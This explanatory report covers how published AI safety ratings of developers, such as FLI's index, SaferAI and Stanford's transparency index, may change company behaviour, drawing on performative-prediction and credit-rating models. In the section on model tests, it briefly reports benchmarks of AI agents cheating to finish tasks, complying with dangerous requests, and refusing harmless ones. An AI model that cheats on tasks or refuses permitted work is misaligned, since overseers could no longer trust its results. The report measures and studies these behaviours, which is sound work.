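# How published safety ratings change the behaviour of AI developers

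## AI safety ratings and the ways publishing them can change behaviour

An AI safety rating is a grade, score or rank that an outside body publishes for an AI developer's safety practices. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large general-purpose AI models. Their safety practices range from testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release to protecting employees who report problems. Regular ratings began in 2023 and 2024. Most of the raters are nonprofits and university researchers with no legal power over the companies, so a rating can change what a developer does only if somebody acts on it.

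Raters look at quite different things, so what a company would have to do to earn a better score depends on the rater.

### What each rating covers

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. About twice a year, its expert panel gives the leading developers letter grades on a long list of indicators, the individual items that a rating scores, such as whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy.

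SaferAI, a nonprofit research organisation, grades only companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, when the framework does not mention it, to 100%. Vague wording lowers the score, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". The criteria fall into four dimensions of equal weight. Anthropic got 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, which averages to 34%, the highest of the twelve. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

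All of SaferAI's evidence comes from documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that its ratings may therefore be too low for a company that has good practices but documents little of what it does, and too high for one that makes detailed commitments but doesn't follow through well. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it graded. That framework, from the Emirati company G42, came third with 24%.

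Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) measures how much companies tell the public about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclose, including where the training data came from, how much computing power the training took, and what happens to the model after release. Seven companies wrote transparency reports for the index. The researchers collected the information on the other six themselves, with some help from AI agents. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A high score does not guarantee a safe model, since a company that published alarming test results in full would still earn the points for publishing them.

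AI Lab Watch, produced by Zach Stein-Perlman alone, focuses on what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* presents a version rebuilt from scratch, with percentage scores and a clickable grid. One commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean, a fair question about any of these scales. According to FLI, the site was last updated in September 2025.

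These ratings partly depend on one another. FLI grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence that SaferAI supplied, and it also draws on AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. The scores still differ. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments and the other raters also counted things like safety research. A company could therefore raise its score in one rating without raising it in another.

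### How FLI arrives at a grade

For its Summer 2026 edition, published in July, FLI first chose nine companies, mainly by how well their models performed on the public leaderboard of Arena, an evaluation company, and by whether they were still investing in more advanced models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

It then chose 37 indicators in six domains, 35 of them from the previous edition. Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks on those tests. Current Harms (nine) covers results on public safety benchmarks, user privacy, serious incidents and military use. Safety Frameworks has four indicators. Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Governance and Accountability (four) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of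 whistleblowers. Information Sharing (ten) includes whether the company has signed voluntary codes and whether it answered FLI's own questionnaire.

FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public: research papers, policy documents, news reports, and the technical documents that companies issue with a new model. To fill the gaps, FLI emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Five of the nine companies replied. FLI cannot check individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are true, which it considers a significant limitation. It also says it can have trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that just discloses little.

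Seven reviewers then received the evidence, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sharon Li and the governance scholar Robert Trager. Each graded the domains that matched their expertise. The standards were absolute, so every company could have earned an A. FLI set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer might base the governance grade on a company's record with whistleblowers, while another might give more weight to who controls the board. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

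| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The numbers follow the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on, with a plus or minus changing the value by roughly a third of a point. The letter grades appear to be rounded down. Anthropic's 2.66 is just below the 2.7 needed for a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 below the score needed for a C+. The overall score is a plain average of six domains, so each domain counts for a sixth of it, whether it has four indicators or ten. If a company's average in one domain rises by a full grade, such as from a D to a C, its overall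 score rises by about 0.17, which would have been enough to give OpenAI a C+.

An average also doesn't show how much a company's grades vary between domains. Anthropic's ranged from B+ for information sharing to D+ for existential safety. No company scored higher than D+ for existential safety, and six of the nine got an F.

Reviewers who choose their own weights can discount a policy that looks good on paper. In its comments on Meta, FLI calls the scores for the quality of the company's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermines them. A fixed checklist could easily miss that. But outsiders can't trace a grade back to its causes, because FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. SaferAI, by contrast, publishes its weights and its reasons for all 780 pairings of company and criterion, so a company could roughly estimate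 how much a new paragraph in its framework would add to its score.

### Rating a company and testing a model

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that none of these grades certifies how safely a particular model behaves in use. To measure that, a tester has to send the model requests or set it tasks and count what it does, which requires little from the developer beyond access to the product. Several published rankings now use such tests, and three of them appeared in the first days of December 2026.

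One safety rating is the Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The index combines five evaluations into a score for how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Without the second criterion, a model that refused everything would come top. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation. Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind the index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both build AI models.

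*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December. The tracker holds results from 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, cheats to get an ordinary job done. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose report is dated six days earlier, cheated in 18.6%. A single grade for Google DeepMind could not show this difference between its models.

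Arena followed on 3 December with a ranking of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, gave each one to every model five times in a sealed environment with no internet connection, and had other models judge whether the agent had helped. On average the agents complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. The average rises to 28.8% if five attempts at the same request count as one trial. Both averages come from the same runs, so here too the score depends on how the rater counts.

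Two slightly older rankings belong with these. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four models by how much it would cost an attacker to defeat their safeguards. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ranks models by their average score on six tests of high-risk behaviour (CAIS, *AI Safety Newsletter #66*).

Tests like these give first-hand evidence, which FLI and SaferAI mostly lack. But testing a released model doesn't show whether executives can overrule the company's safety staff, or how the company handles models it uses only internally. The results also become outdated when a new model comes out, and the tester has to start again. The two approaches overlap a little because FLI's Current Harms domain includes results from safety benchmarks run by outside groups, including CAIS.

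### What can happen once a score is public

Unlike a weather forecast, a rating can change the thing it describes, because the people in charge of that thing can read the rating. Such a change is called a performative effect. For example, a driver sees her speed on a roadside display and slows down.

That driver did what the people who put up the display wanted, but people do not always respond to being measured that way. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people gain by doing well on it. If a call centre pays its staff to keep calls short, call length soon stops being a sign of who is good at solving customers' problems.

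Teaching to the rating means raising a score without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure, as when pupils drilled on old exam papers gain marks faster than they learn the subject. An AI developer could do this by training a model on the questions in a safety benchmark, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The problem is harder to see when ratings cover a company's practices. On its summary page for the index, the Future of Life Institute advises each company on how to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". It recommends that several companies establish and publicise a whistleblower policy, and that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Both changes might raise a score, but a company can make the first by writing a document, and whether anything else changes depends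 on whether employees come to trust it. The second takes power away from the company's leaders.

So far the rating has only informed people, who may use or ignore it. A hard-wired rating is one that a law, contract or purchasing rule uses as a condition. For example, an employer may let its staff hire only cars with five stars for crash safety. Such a condition needs a threshold, which can produce a cliff effect, where a small change in rating across the threshold has a large consequence. If the pass mark is 50, a student with 49 has to repeat the year. Similarly, if a government bought AI services only from companies with a C+ or better in FLI's index, OpenAI would lose that business because its score is 0.02 too low.

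### Routes from a score to a developer's decisions

Without such a rule, a rating can change developers' behaviour only through people who have some influence over them. Wan and colleagues hope to support several such groups: policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors.

Artificial Analysis aims its index mainly at customers, offering it as an aid to choosing a model. eWeek considered FLI's index more useful to buyers comparing suppliers' governance than to those ranking products. Businesses that build services on another company's model have a particular reason to care about these ratings because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, they may inherit legal and operational risks from the developer. If a low score led enough buyers to go elsewhere, the developer's revenue would fall.

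Researchers' reactions to ratings could matter as much, because developers compete for skilled staff. A researcher with several offers might hesitate to join a company with an F for safety, and one who already works there might press for changes. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They also say investors can use a rating to judge a company's exposure to AI-related risks. That judgement would affect managers through the price and terms of new funding.

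News coverage brings the scores to all these people. FLI lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that featured its December 2025 edition. Coverage can also focus on findings other than the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took its headline from FLI's finding that four leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

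Ratings can save regulators work. An official can start from SaferAI's line-by-line assessments to check whether companies' frameworks meet a legal requirement, or to find where voluntary practice falls short and a new rule might help. A developer that expects officials to read these assessments has a reason to improve its framework before regulators require it to.

Published ratings can change behaviour through managers' pride, even if no outsider acts on them. Executives follow their rivals closely, and few would enjoy seeing their own company at the bottom of a public table. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for the 2025 transparency index, and all five landed in the middle. They guess that big companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. A comparison with rivals also helps people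 inside a company who already want to do more to make their case. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a developer that matched the best provision among the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would be hard for a colleague to call any one of those provisions impossible when a competitor had already adopted it.

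## Models of ratings that alter what they rate

When people act on a rating, the rated company may become safer, become less safe, or just get better at scoring well. Several models from computer science, economics and sociology help predict which. Most were built for loans, bond markets or employees' pay, so some of their assumptions fit AI developers badly.

### Ratings that make themselves true

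Suppose a number from 0 to 1 describes how safe a developer's practices are, and a rater gives a good grade to any developer it expects to reach 0.5. A good grade attracts customers and investors, and the developer spends some of their money on safety staff, which raises its number to 0.8. A developer with a bad grade doesn't get that money, cuts its safety team, and ends up at 0.2. A rater who checked a year later would conclude that the grade was right in either case, because the developer would be above 0.5 after a good grade and below it after a bad one.

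Either grade is a self-confirming rating, meaning that it comes true because people act on it. The rater turns out to be right in both cases, although the developer is far safer after a good grade than after a bad one. A tiny difference in the rater's forecast could decide the outcome, since a developer expected to reach 0.49 ends at 0.2 and one expected to reach 0.51 ends at 0.8. Both grades confirm themselves only if the pass mark lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If it were 0.1, a developer would pass even after a bad grade, so the bad grade would be wrong.

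*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) presents a general theory of such cases. One example is a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes the default more likely. Machine learning normally assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. The paper replaces this with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of outcomes that follows once people act on the predictions of a model with setting θ. For the developer above, the map has only two entries, 0.8 for a good grade and 0.2 for a bad one.

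They then distinguish two goals a forecaster might have. A prediction is performatively stable if no other prediction would have fitted the resulting outcomes better. Both grades in the example are stable. A performatively optimal prediction has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the outcomes it would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable forecast can differ from the one with the lowest prediction error, and their formulas also apply to a rater. Suppose that, before any forecast is published, a careful developer has a 70% chance of getting through the year without a serious incident and a careless one has a 30% chance. People's reactions to a published forecast then push the real chance further from 50%, by a quarter of the forecast's own distance from 50%. If the rater forecasts 70% for the careful developer, the real chance becomes 75%,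 and if the rater updates the forecast to 75%, the real chance becomes 76.25%. Further updates approach 76.7%, where the forecast and the real chance agree. In general, the stable forecast lies μ/(1 − ε) from 50%, where μ is the initial distance from 50% (here 0.2) and ε is the strength of the reaction (here 0.25).

The optimal forecast, meaning the most accurate one for the rater, lies μ/(1 − 2ε) from 50%, which is 40 points. The rater would therefore forecast a 90% chance of a clean year for the careful developer, whose real chance would be 80%, and 10% for the careless one, whose real chance would be 20%. The average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 under the stable forecast, because exaggerating the forecasts makes the outcomes easier to predict. It also lowers the careless developer's chance of a clean year, which was 23.3% under the stable forecast. A rater that cared about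 safety would aim for something other than accuracy.

A stable prediction can also be inaccurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the only stable prediction has the highest error of any available, and a forecaster who keeps updating on new data can settle on it. Stable predictions are also much easier to recognise than optimal ones. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a forecaster can test for stability by looking at outcomes under the model already in use, but testing for optimality requires knowing what every other model would have led to. The Future of Life Institute can check whether a company that got a D went on to behave like a D company, but it can't see what the company would have done with a C.

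People's responses to a prediction can make it true or false. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two kinds of hospital forecast. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra care that prevents it. An AI safety rating could also make itself false. Suppose the pass mark is a safety score of 0.5. A developer embarrassed by a failing grade improves its score to 0.7, but after a passing grade its managers relax and the score falls to 0.4. A rater who updated the grade each year to match the latest score would be wrong every year, because the developer would respond to each new grade by moving to the other side of the pass mark.

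Developers that start with slightly different grades should drift apart if grades are self-fulfilling, but the low scorers should catch up if grades are self-defeating.

### When a grade changes the price of money

Economists have studied this kind of feedback most closely in credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models a company whose interest payments rise when its rating falls. The owners default when cash flow drops so low that keeping the company going is no longer worthwhile. The rating agency aims only to match its ratings to the probability of default. If it becomes stricter, interest payments rise and the owners default sooner. This makes default more likely, so the stricter ratings are accurate.

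Since each side's move reinforces the other's, there can be several equilibria, meaning combinations of rating policy and default policy that neither side wants to change. Manso calls the extremes the "soft-rating-agency" and "tough-rating-agency" equilibria. Ratings are accurate in both, but in one numerical example the expected cost of bankruptcy is about 10% of the company's asset value in the tough equilibrium and close to zero in the soft one. A small shock can eliminate the soft equilibrium. The agency then tightens a little, the owners respond, the agency tightens again, and a highly rated company may drop several grades or default at once. There is only one equilibrium if interest payments don't depend on the rating, or if cash flow follows one standard model.

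Rating agencies have found this circularity hard to handle. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard & Poor's explained why its ratings usually ignored contracts that penalise a company for being downgraded: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense." Three years later, Manso reports, the agency republished the explanation, correcting it to say that ratings could reflect a company's vulnerability to such contracts.

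With two agencies, only the tough equilibrium survives if the contracts use the lower rating, and only the soft equilibrium survives if they use the higher one. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts, of which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. By the same logic, a customer who relied on the lowest of a developer's AI safety ratings would give the strictest rater the most influence.

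Manso concludes that agencies should choose the soft equilibrium, and that a small continuing fee from the companies they rate would give them a reason to. That advice doesn't carry over to AI. Lower interest directly helps a borrower survive, which is what a credit rating measures. Cheaper funding doesn't directly make an AI model safer, and a developer might well spend the money on computing power for a more capable model. The assumption that a good grade pays for safety is therefore the weakest part of the 0.8 and 0.2 example. If it is wrong, a lenient rating makes funding cheaper for the developer while removing a reason to improve safety.

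A rating can also affect a company without telling anyone anything new. Boot and Milbourn (2002) argue that ratings help investors settle on the same expectation. Their working paper, *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms*, became an article by Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006).

Suppose a company borrows $100 million. It can choose a safe project that returns $210 million for certain, or a risky one that returns $270 million half the time and otherwise nothing. Lenders can't see which it picks, and four in ten of the companies that look just like it have only the risky project. If lenders expect companies with a choice to pick the safe project, they need $125 million back to break even. The company then keeps $85 million from the safe project, against an average of $72.5 million from the risky one, so it picks the safe project, as lenders expected. If lenders expect companies with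 a choice to pick the risky project, they need $200 million back. The safe project would then leave the company $10 million and the risky one an average of $35 million, so it picks the risky project, and lenders are again correct.

A rating can change a company's behaviour if enough lenders are bound to follow it. In this example, once more than two thirds of the money comes from lenders who trust a good rating, the company does better by playing safe whatever the other lenders believe, so they may as well trust the rating too. Boot and Milbourn cite pension funds as such lenders, because their guidelines often allow only highly rated investments. They also describe an unwritten bargain in which the agency warns a company of a possible downgrade and the company promises to fix the problem to keep its rating.

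The Future of Life Institute's advice to companies resembles the agency's side of that bargain. But the bargain works only if a large group of investors or customers will act on the rating. For AI developers, this model predicts that a rating has little effect until enough people follow it, and that its effect then grows abruptly.

### Rated work and unrated work

These models treat safety as a single quantity, but in practice it consists of many tasks, and a rating covers only some of them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study how to reward someone when only part of their job is measured. In their example, paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores may make the teachers work harder, but it may also lead them to spend less time on curiosity and writing and more on the basic skills tested.

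Let *a* be an AI developer's effort on work that a rating covers, and *b* its effort on everything else that contributes to safety. Suppose safety equals √a + √b, so each extra unit of either kind of effort adds less safety than the one before.

| Rated effort (a) | Unrated effort (b) | Total effort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | 5.00 |

A developer that moves from (5, 5) to (9, 1) raises its score but becomes less safe. If it moves to (9, 4) instead, both its score and its safety rise. The rater would give the same score in both cases because it sees only *a*. With *a* at 9, the developer becomes safer only if its total effort rises from 10 to at least 11.17, an increase of about 12%.

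The effect of shifting effort toward rated work also depends on how the company divided its effort before. If the division was even, a small shift from (5, 5) to (6, 4) lowers safety only from 4.47 to 4.45. If the company had been neglecting the rated work, at (1, 9), a move to (5, 5) would raise safety from 4 to 4.47 with no extra effort. A rating that covers neglected work can therefore improve safety even when it only shifts effort from other work.

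Holmstrom and Milgrom derive how strongly to reward the measured task. The main part of their formula is B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of measured (rated) and unmeasured (unrated) work, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unrated work that each extra unit of rated work displaces. If a unit of rated work displaces half a unit of unrated work, and unrated work is worth twice as much per unit, the formula gives zero, so the best reward is zero. If the tasks make each other easier, the ratio is negative and the reward should be stronger than if the tasks didn't affect each other.

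They also prove a more extreme result about a contractor who renovates a house. The contractor can freely shift attention between finishing on time, which is easy to measure, and working carefully, which isn't. If the job is worthless without careful work, the client should pay a fixed fee with no bonus for speed. The proof assumes the contractor is willing to do a fair amount of work without any bonus. AI developers may be similar, since they did safety work before anyone graded it, and a rating could divert effort they were already making.

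Whether a rating takes effort away from unrated work depends on how the rated and unrated work interact. To write a safety framework that names a danger threshold, a company has to work out how to test for the danger, which could make the testing easier. But if the same few experts write the documents and run the tests, a deadline for one leaves less time for the other. A rich company can increase spending faster than it can hire experienced staff, so this effect is probably strongest in the months before a new edition of a rating and weaker over several years.

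In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer can also choose how strong the reward is. An AI rater chooses its indicators but not the strength of the reward, because customers, investors and journalists decide how much a good score is worth.

### Why effort gathers near a pass mark

The value of a better score may also depend on where the company starts. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) reviews models of people who adjust to an algorithm that evaluates them. Many of these models assume that a person cares only about passing, and makes a change if the reward for passing outweighs the effort or expense of the change. The change may not be a real improvement. A student who studies harder to get into a school becomes a better student, but a borrower who opens extra credit card accounts to raise a credit score is no more likely to repay.

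Suppose a developer earns a reward B, such as a government contract, if its score passes a threshold t. Its underlying score is e, and the published score differs from e by a random error, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The error could come from which reviewers took part or which evidence they happened to see. The chance of passing is then Φ((e − t)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value of a slightly higher e is the slope of that curve times the reward:

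Bφ((e − t)/σ)/σ

Here φ is the bell curve, so the incentive is strongest at the threshold and weakens on both sides. The table shows what a developer gains by raising its underlying score by 0.1 when σ is also 0.1.

| Starting position | Chance of passing before | Chance of passing after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 below | 0.003% | 0.13% |
| 0.2 below | 2.3% | 16% |
| 0.02 below | 42% | 79% |
| 0.1 above | 84% | 98% |

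A developer 0.02 below the threshold gains 37 percentage points from the improvement, while one 0.4 below gains almost nothing. OpenAI's score was 0.02 short of a C+ in the institute's summer index. If many developers faced such a threshold, their scores should bunch slightly above it, and they would have little reason to go much further.

A developer far below the line might still rise above it in one go. Moving from 0.4 below the line to 0.1 above raises its chance of passing from practically zero to 84%, which could be worth the effort if B is large. It has no reason to stop halfway, so under this model weak developers will either make a big effort or ignore the rating.

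A less precise rating spreads the incentive across more developers. When σ is 0.5, the same gain of 0.1 raises the chance of being rated above the line from 21% to 27% for the developer 0.4 below it, and from 48% to 56% for the one just below it. A more accurate rating can therefore give the weakest companies less reason to improve.

A developer that crosses a rating threshold gets the same benefit however it raised its score. Near the threshold, an easy improvement in documentation counts for as much as a difficult improvement in testing, so the incentive to focus on work that the rating measures should be strongest there. Researchers have measured such cliff effects in credit markets, where rules have relied on ratings for decades.

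### When using a model makes it less true

Sociologists have studied the same kind of feedback in the history of finance. In *Is Economics Performative?*, Donald MacKenzie (2006) argues that economics affects the economy as well as describing it. The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for sentences that carry out an action, such as "I apologise".

A column in New England Diary summarises the degrees of performativity that MacKenzie distinguishes. At the most basic level, people use an economic idea as a tool. In effective performativity, using the idea makes something happen. In "Barnesian" performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using it makes the world more like the idea. A journalist who quotes a company's AI safety grade is using the rating at the basic level. The rating is effectively performative if the article leads the company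 to change something, and Barnesian if the company comes to resemble its grade, as in the self-confirming example.

In *MacKenzie's Engine*, Healy (2006) points out that the weakest version of the idea is hardly worth proving, because people carry out all economic activity and their ideas are bound to play some part in it. At the other extreme, MacKenzie rejects the claim that any formula would come true if important enough people proposed it. The interesting cases lie in between and need evidence of a particular mechanism.

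MacKenzie's main case is the Black–Scholes model, published in 1973, which calculates what an option should cost. A typical option gives its holder the right to buy shares at a set price up to a set date. MacKenzie and Bamford recount in *Counterperformativity* that options sold for 30–40% more than the model's prices on the day the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973. Traders then began to subscribe to price sheets from Fischer Black, one of the model's inventors. They used the sheets to find two options on the same share whose prices were out of line with each other, then bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one. Such trading narrows the differences, and the model went on to do well in early statistical tests. MacKenzie and Bamford caution that the new exchange also brought more competition among traders, which could have lowered prices anyway.

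Later, use of the model seems to have made it less true, which MacKenzie and Bamford call counterperformativity. During the 1980s, investment funds used the model to limit their losses by selling more as prices fell. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. The most widely used share futures fell by 29%, which had a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰ under the model's assumptions. It is hard to establish how much this selling contributed to the crash. To the extent that it did, people following the model helped cause a fall that was almost impossible under its assumptions. Option prices have fitted the model less well since.

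The example closest to AI safety ratings comes from the years before the financial crisis of 2007–08. Credit-rating agencies used software to rate bundles of loans, and let banks download it. A bank could keep changing the loans in a bundle until it found the highest-paying mix that still earned a high rating. Riskier loans pay more, so this was close to searching for the riskiest mix that would pass. Securities built from subprime mortgages, which are loans to less reliable borrowers, later defaulted at roughly a hundred times the rates in the 2006 version of Standard & Poor's model. MacKenzie and Bamford consider the model's rates defensible given earlier experience, and blame the banks' use of the model for making them wrong. However, American house prices also collapsed, so gaming was not the only cause of the hundredfold gap.

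A developer could similarly search for the sentences that would raise its SaferAI score with the least effort, though this would be harder with the Future of Life Institute's index, because its reviewers' weights aren't public. Developers also have fewer chances to do this than the banks had. A bank could swap thousands of loans in and out of a bundle and rerun the software immediately, whereas a developer has one set of policies and gets a new grade every few months.

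People can also use a model in the hope of making it less accurate. The Options Clearing Corporation, which stands between the buyers and sellers of American options, adopted a family of models in which extreme price movements are fairly common. According to MacKenzie and Bamford, it did so to make such movements less likely. A rater may likewise give a company an F in the hope that the company will improve. If it does, the F will no longer be accurate, but the rating will have had its intended effect. A rater's record of accurate predictions is therefore weak evidence of whether its ratings do any good.

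Foss (2006), in *Pomo Periscope VI*, objects that counterperformativity is a convenient label for failed predictions, since a theory can be called performative if it comes true and counterperformative if it doesn't. The objection is fair when someone applies the label after the event. But MacKenzie and Bamford's definition is narrower than Foss suggests, because it requires that the use of a model cause its failure. A researcher studying AI ratings could predict in advance that, if companies are preparing specifically for what the rating measures, their scores should become a worse guide to their results on independent tests they couldn't prepare for.

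### Nine companies instead of thousands of borrowers

Most of these models describe a rater assessing many small borrowers, workers or applicants, whereas the institute's index covers nine companies, some among the largest in the world.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distribution map stays fixed, so that the same prediction always has the same effect. But large companies remember how the last edition went, so a second F may embarrass them less than the first, or it may finally persuade the board to act. A rater also could not estimate the map from nine companies graded twice a year, especially when new models and new laws are changing the companies' behaviour at the same time.

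Much of the work that Podimata reviews assumes that the rater announces a rule, that the people it judges know the rule exactly, and that adapting is equally hard for all of them. AI developers know only part of the rule, and writing a page of policy takes a much smaller share of Google's resources than of Mistral's. A large developer can also try to change the rule by disputing the evidence, criticising the criteria in public or refusing to answer the questionnaire.

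In the credit models, a worse rating makes funding more expensive. The same could be true for an AI developer that depends on outside investors. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams can draw on the profits of huge advertising businesses, so a grade would have to influence them through customers, staff or pride.

Size can also affect the raters. Manso cites research finding that credit-rating agencies rated large issuers of mortgage-backed securities too favourably, in a market with few big issuers where agencies are less concerned about their reputation. A nonprofit that takes no fees from developers doesn't have that problem, but it may still need their cooperation to get non-public information.

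Finally, the threshold model treats the reward B as fixed, but with so few suppliers, the value of passing depends on who else passes. The only developer to pass could win every contract that requires a pass. If all its main rivals also pass, it gains only the right to compete for those contracts. If none of the leading developers passed, a buyer that needed an advanced model would probably lower the threshold.

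## How AI developers' scores moved after the ratings were published

Three raters have scored some of the same AI developers more than once. If publishing a score pushes a developer to improve, later scores should be higher. Stanford's transparency scores rose sharply after the first edition, but most then fell. Grades from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and scores from SaferAI have recently been flat or falling. The raters also changed their questions, their methods and the companies they covered, so some of the movement comes from changes in measurement.

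### Transparency scores rose, then fell

The average score in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.7 in December 2025. For the first edition, the researchers searched the web for what ten companies had published and checked it against 100 yes-or-no indicators. For the second, they kept the same indicators and standard for earning a point, but asked companies to report on each indicator themselves (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). Fourteen of the 19 companies they contacted agreed.

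Under the new method, a company could raise its score by pointing to published information that the researchers had missed. Because the reports became public, it could also do so by releasing information it had kept private. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Not all of it earned a point, and the average gain was 14.2 points. Without that gain, the 2024 average would have been about 44, so roughly two thirds of the 21-point rise came from information that companies released while taking part.

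The best evidence in any of the three series that a rating changed what developers did comes from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells language models to businesses. Its score rose from 25 to 75 on the same model, Jurassic-2, and about half of its points came from newly disclosed information. During the process, it published its first model card for Jurassic-2, a document describing what the model can do and where it fails, and disclosed the carbon emissions from building the model. It is hard to see what else would have prompted these disclosures within a few months, for a model that was already on sale. But the researchers' request for information had little effect on OpenAI and Meta, whose scores rose by only 1 and 6 points, also on unchanged models.

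The table shows every company with a score in both 2024 and 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

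The index's published average fell by 17 points after 2024, mainly because the companies in it changed. The five that left had averaged about 63, while the four that joined, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. Seven of the nine companies that stayed lost points, but the average for those nine fell only from 55 to 49, and Mistral's drop accounts for 4 of those 6 points.

Wan and colleagues also changed the indicators for 2025, writing 55 new ones, reworking 36 and keeping nine. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now it had to list the abilities it had trained for in the later stages of training. Others became easier, such as the one on data sources, which now required a company to name only its five largest sources instead of all of them. The new list did not lower every score,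 since IBM and Writer, which sells AI models to businesses, both gained. On almost every indicator, IBM's answers follow the format of sample answers that the researchers supplied, so the index clearly influenced how IBM reports, though its 31-point rise may also have had other causes.

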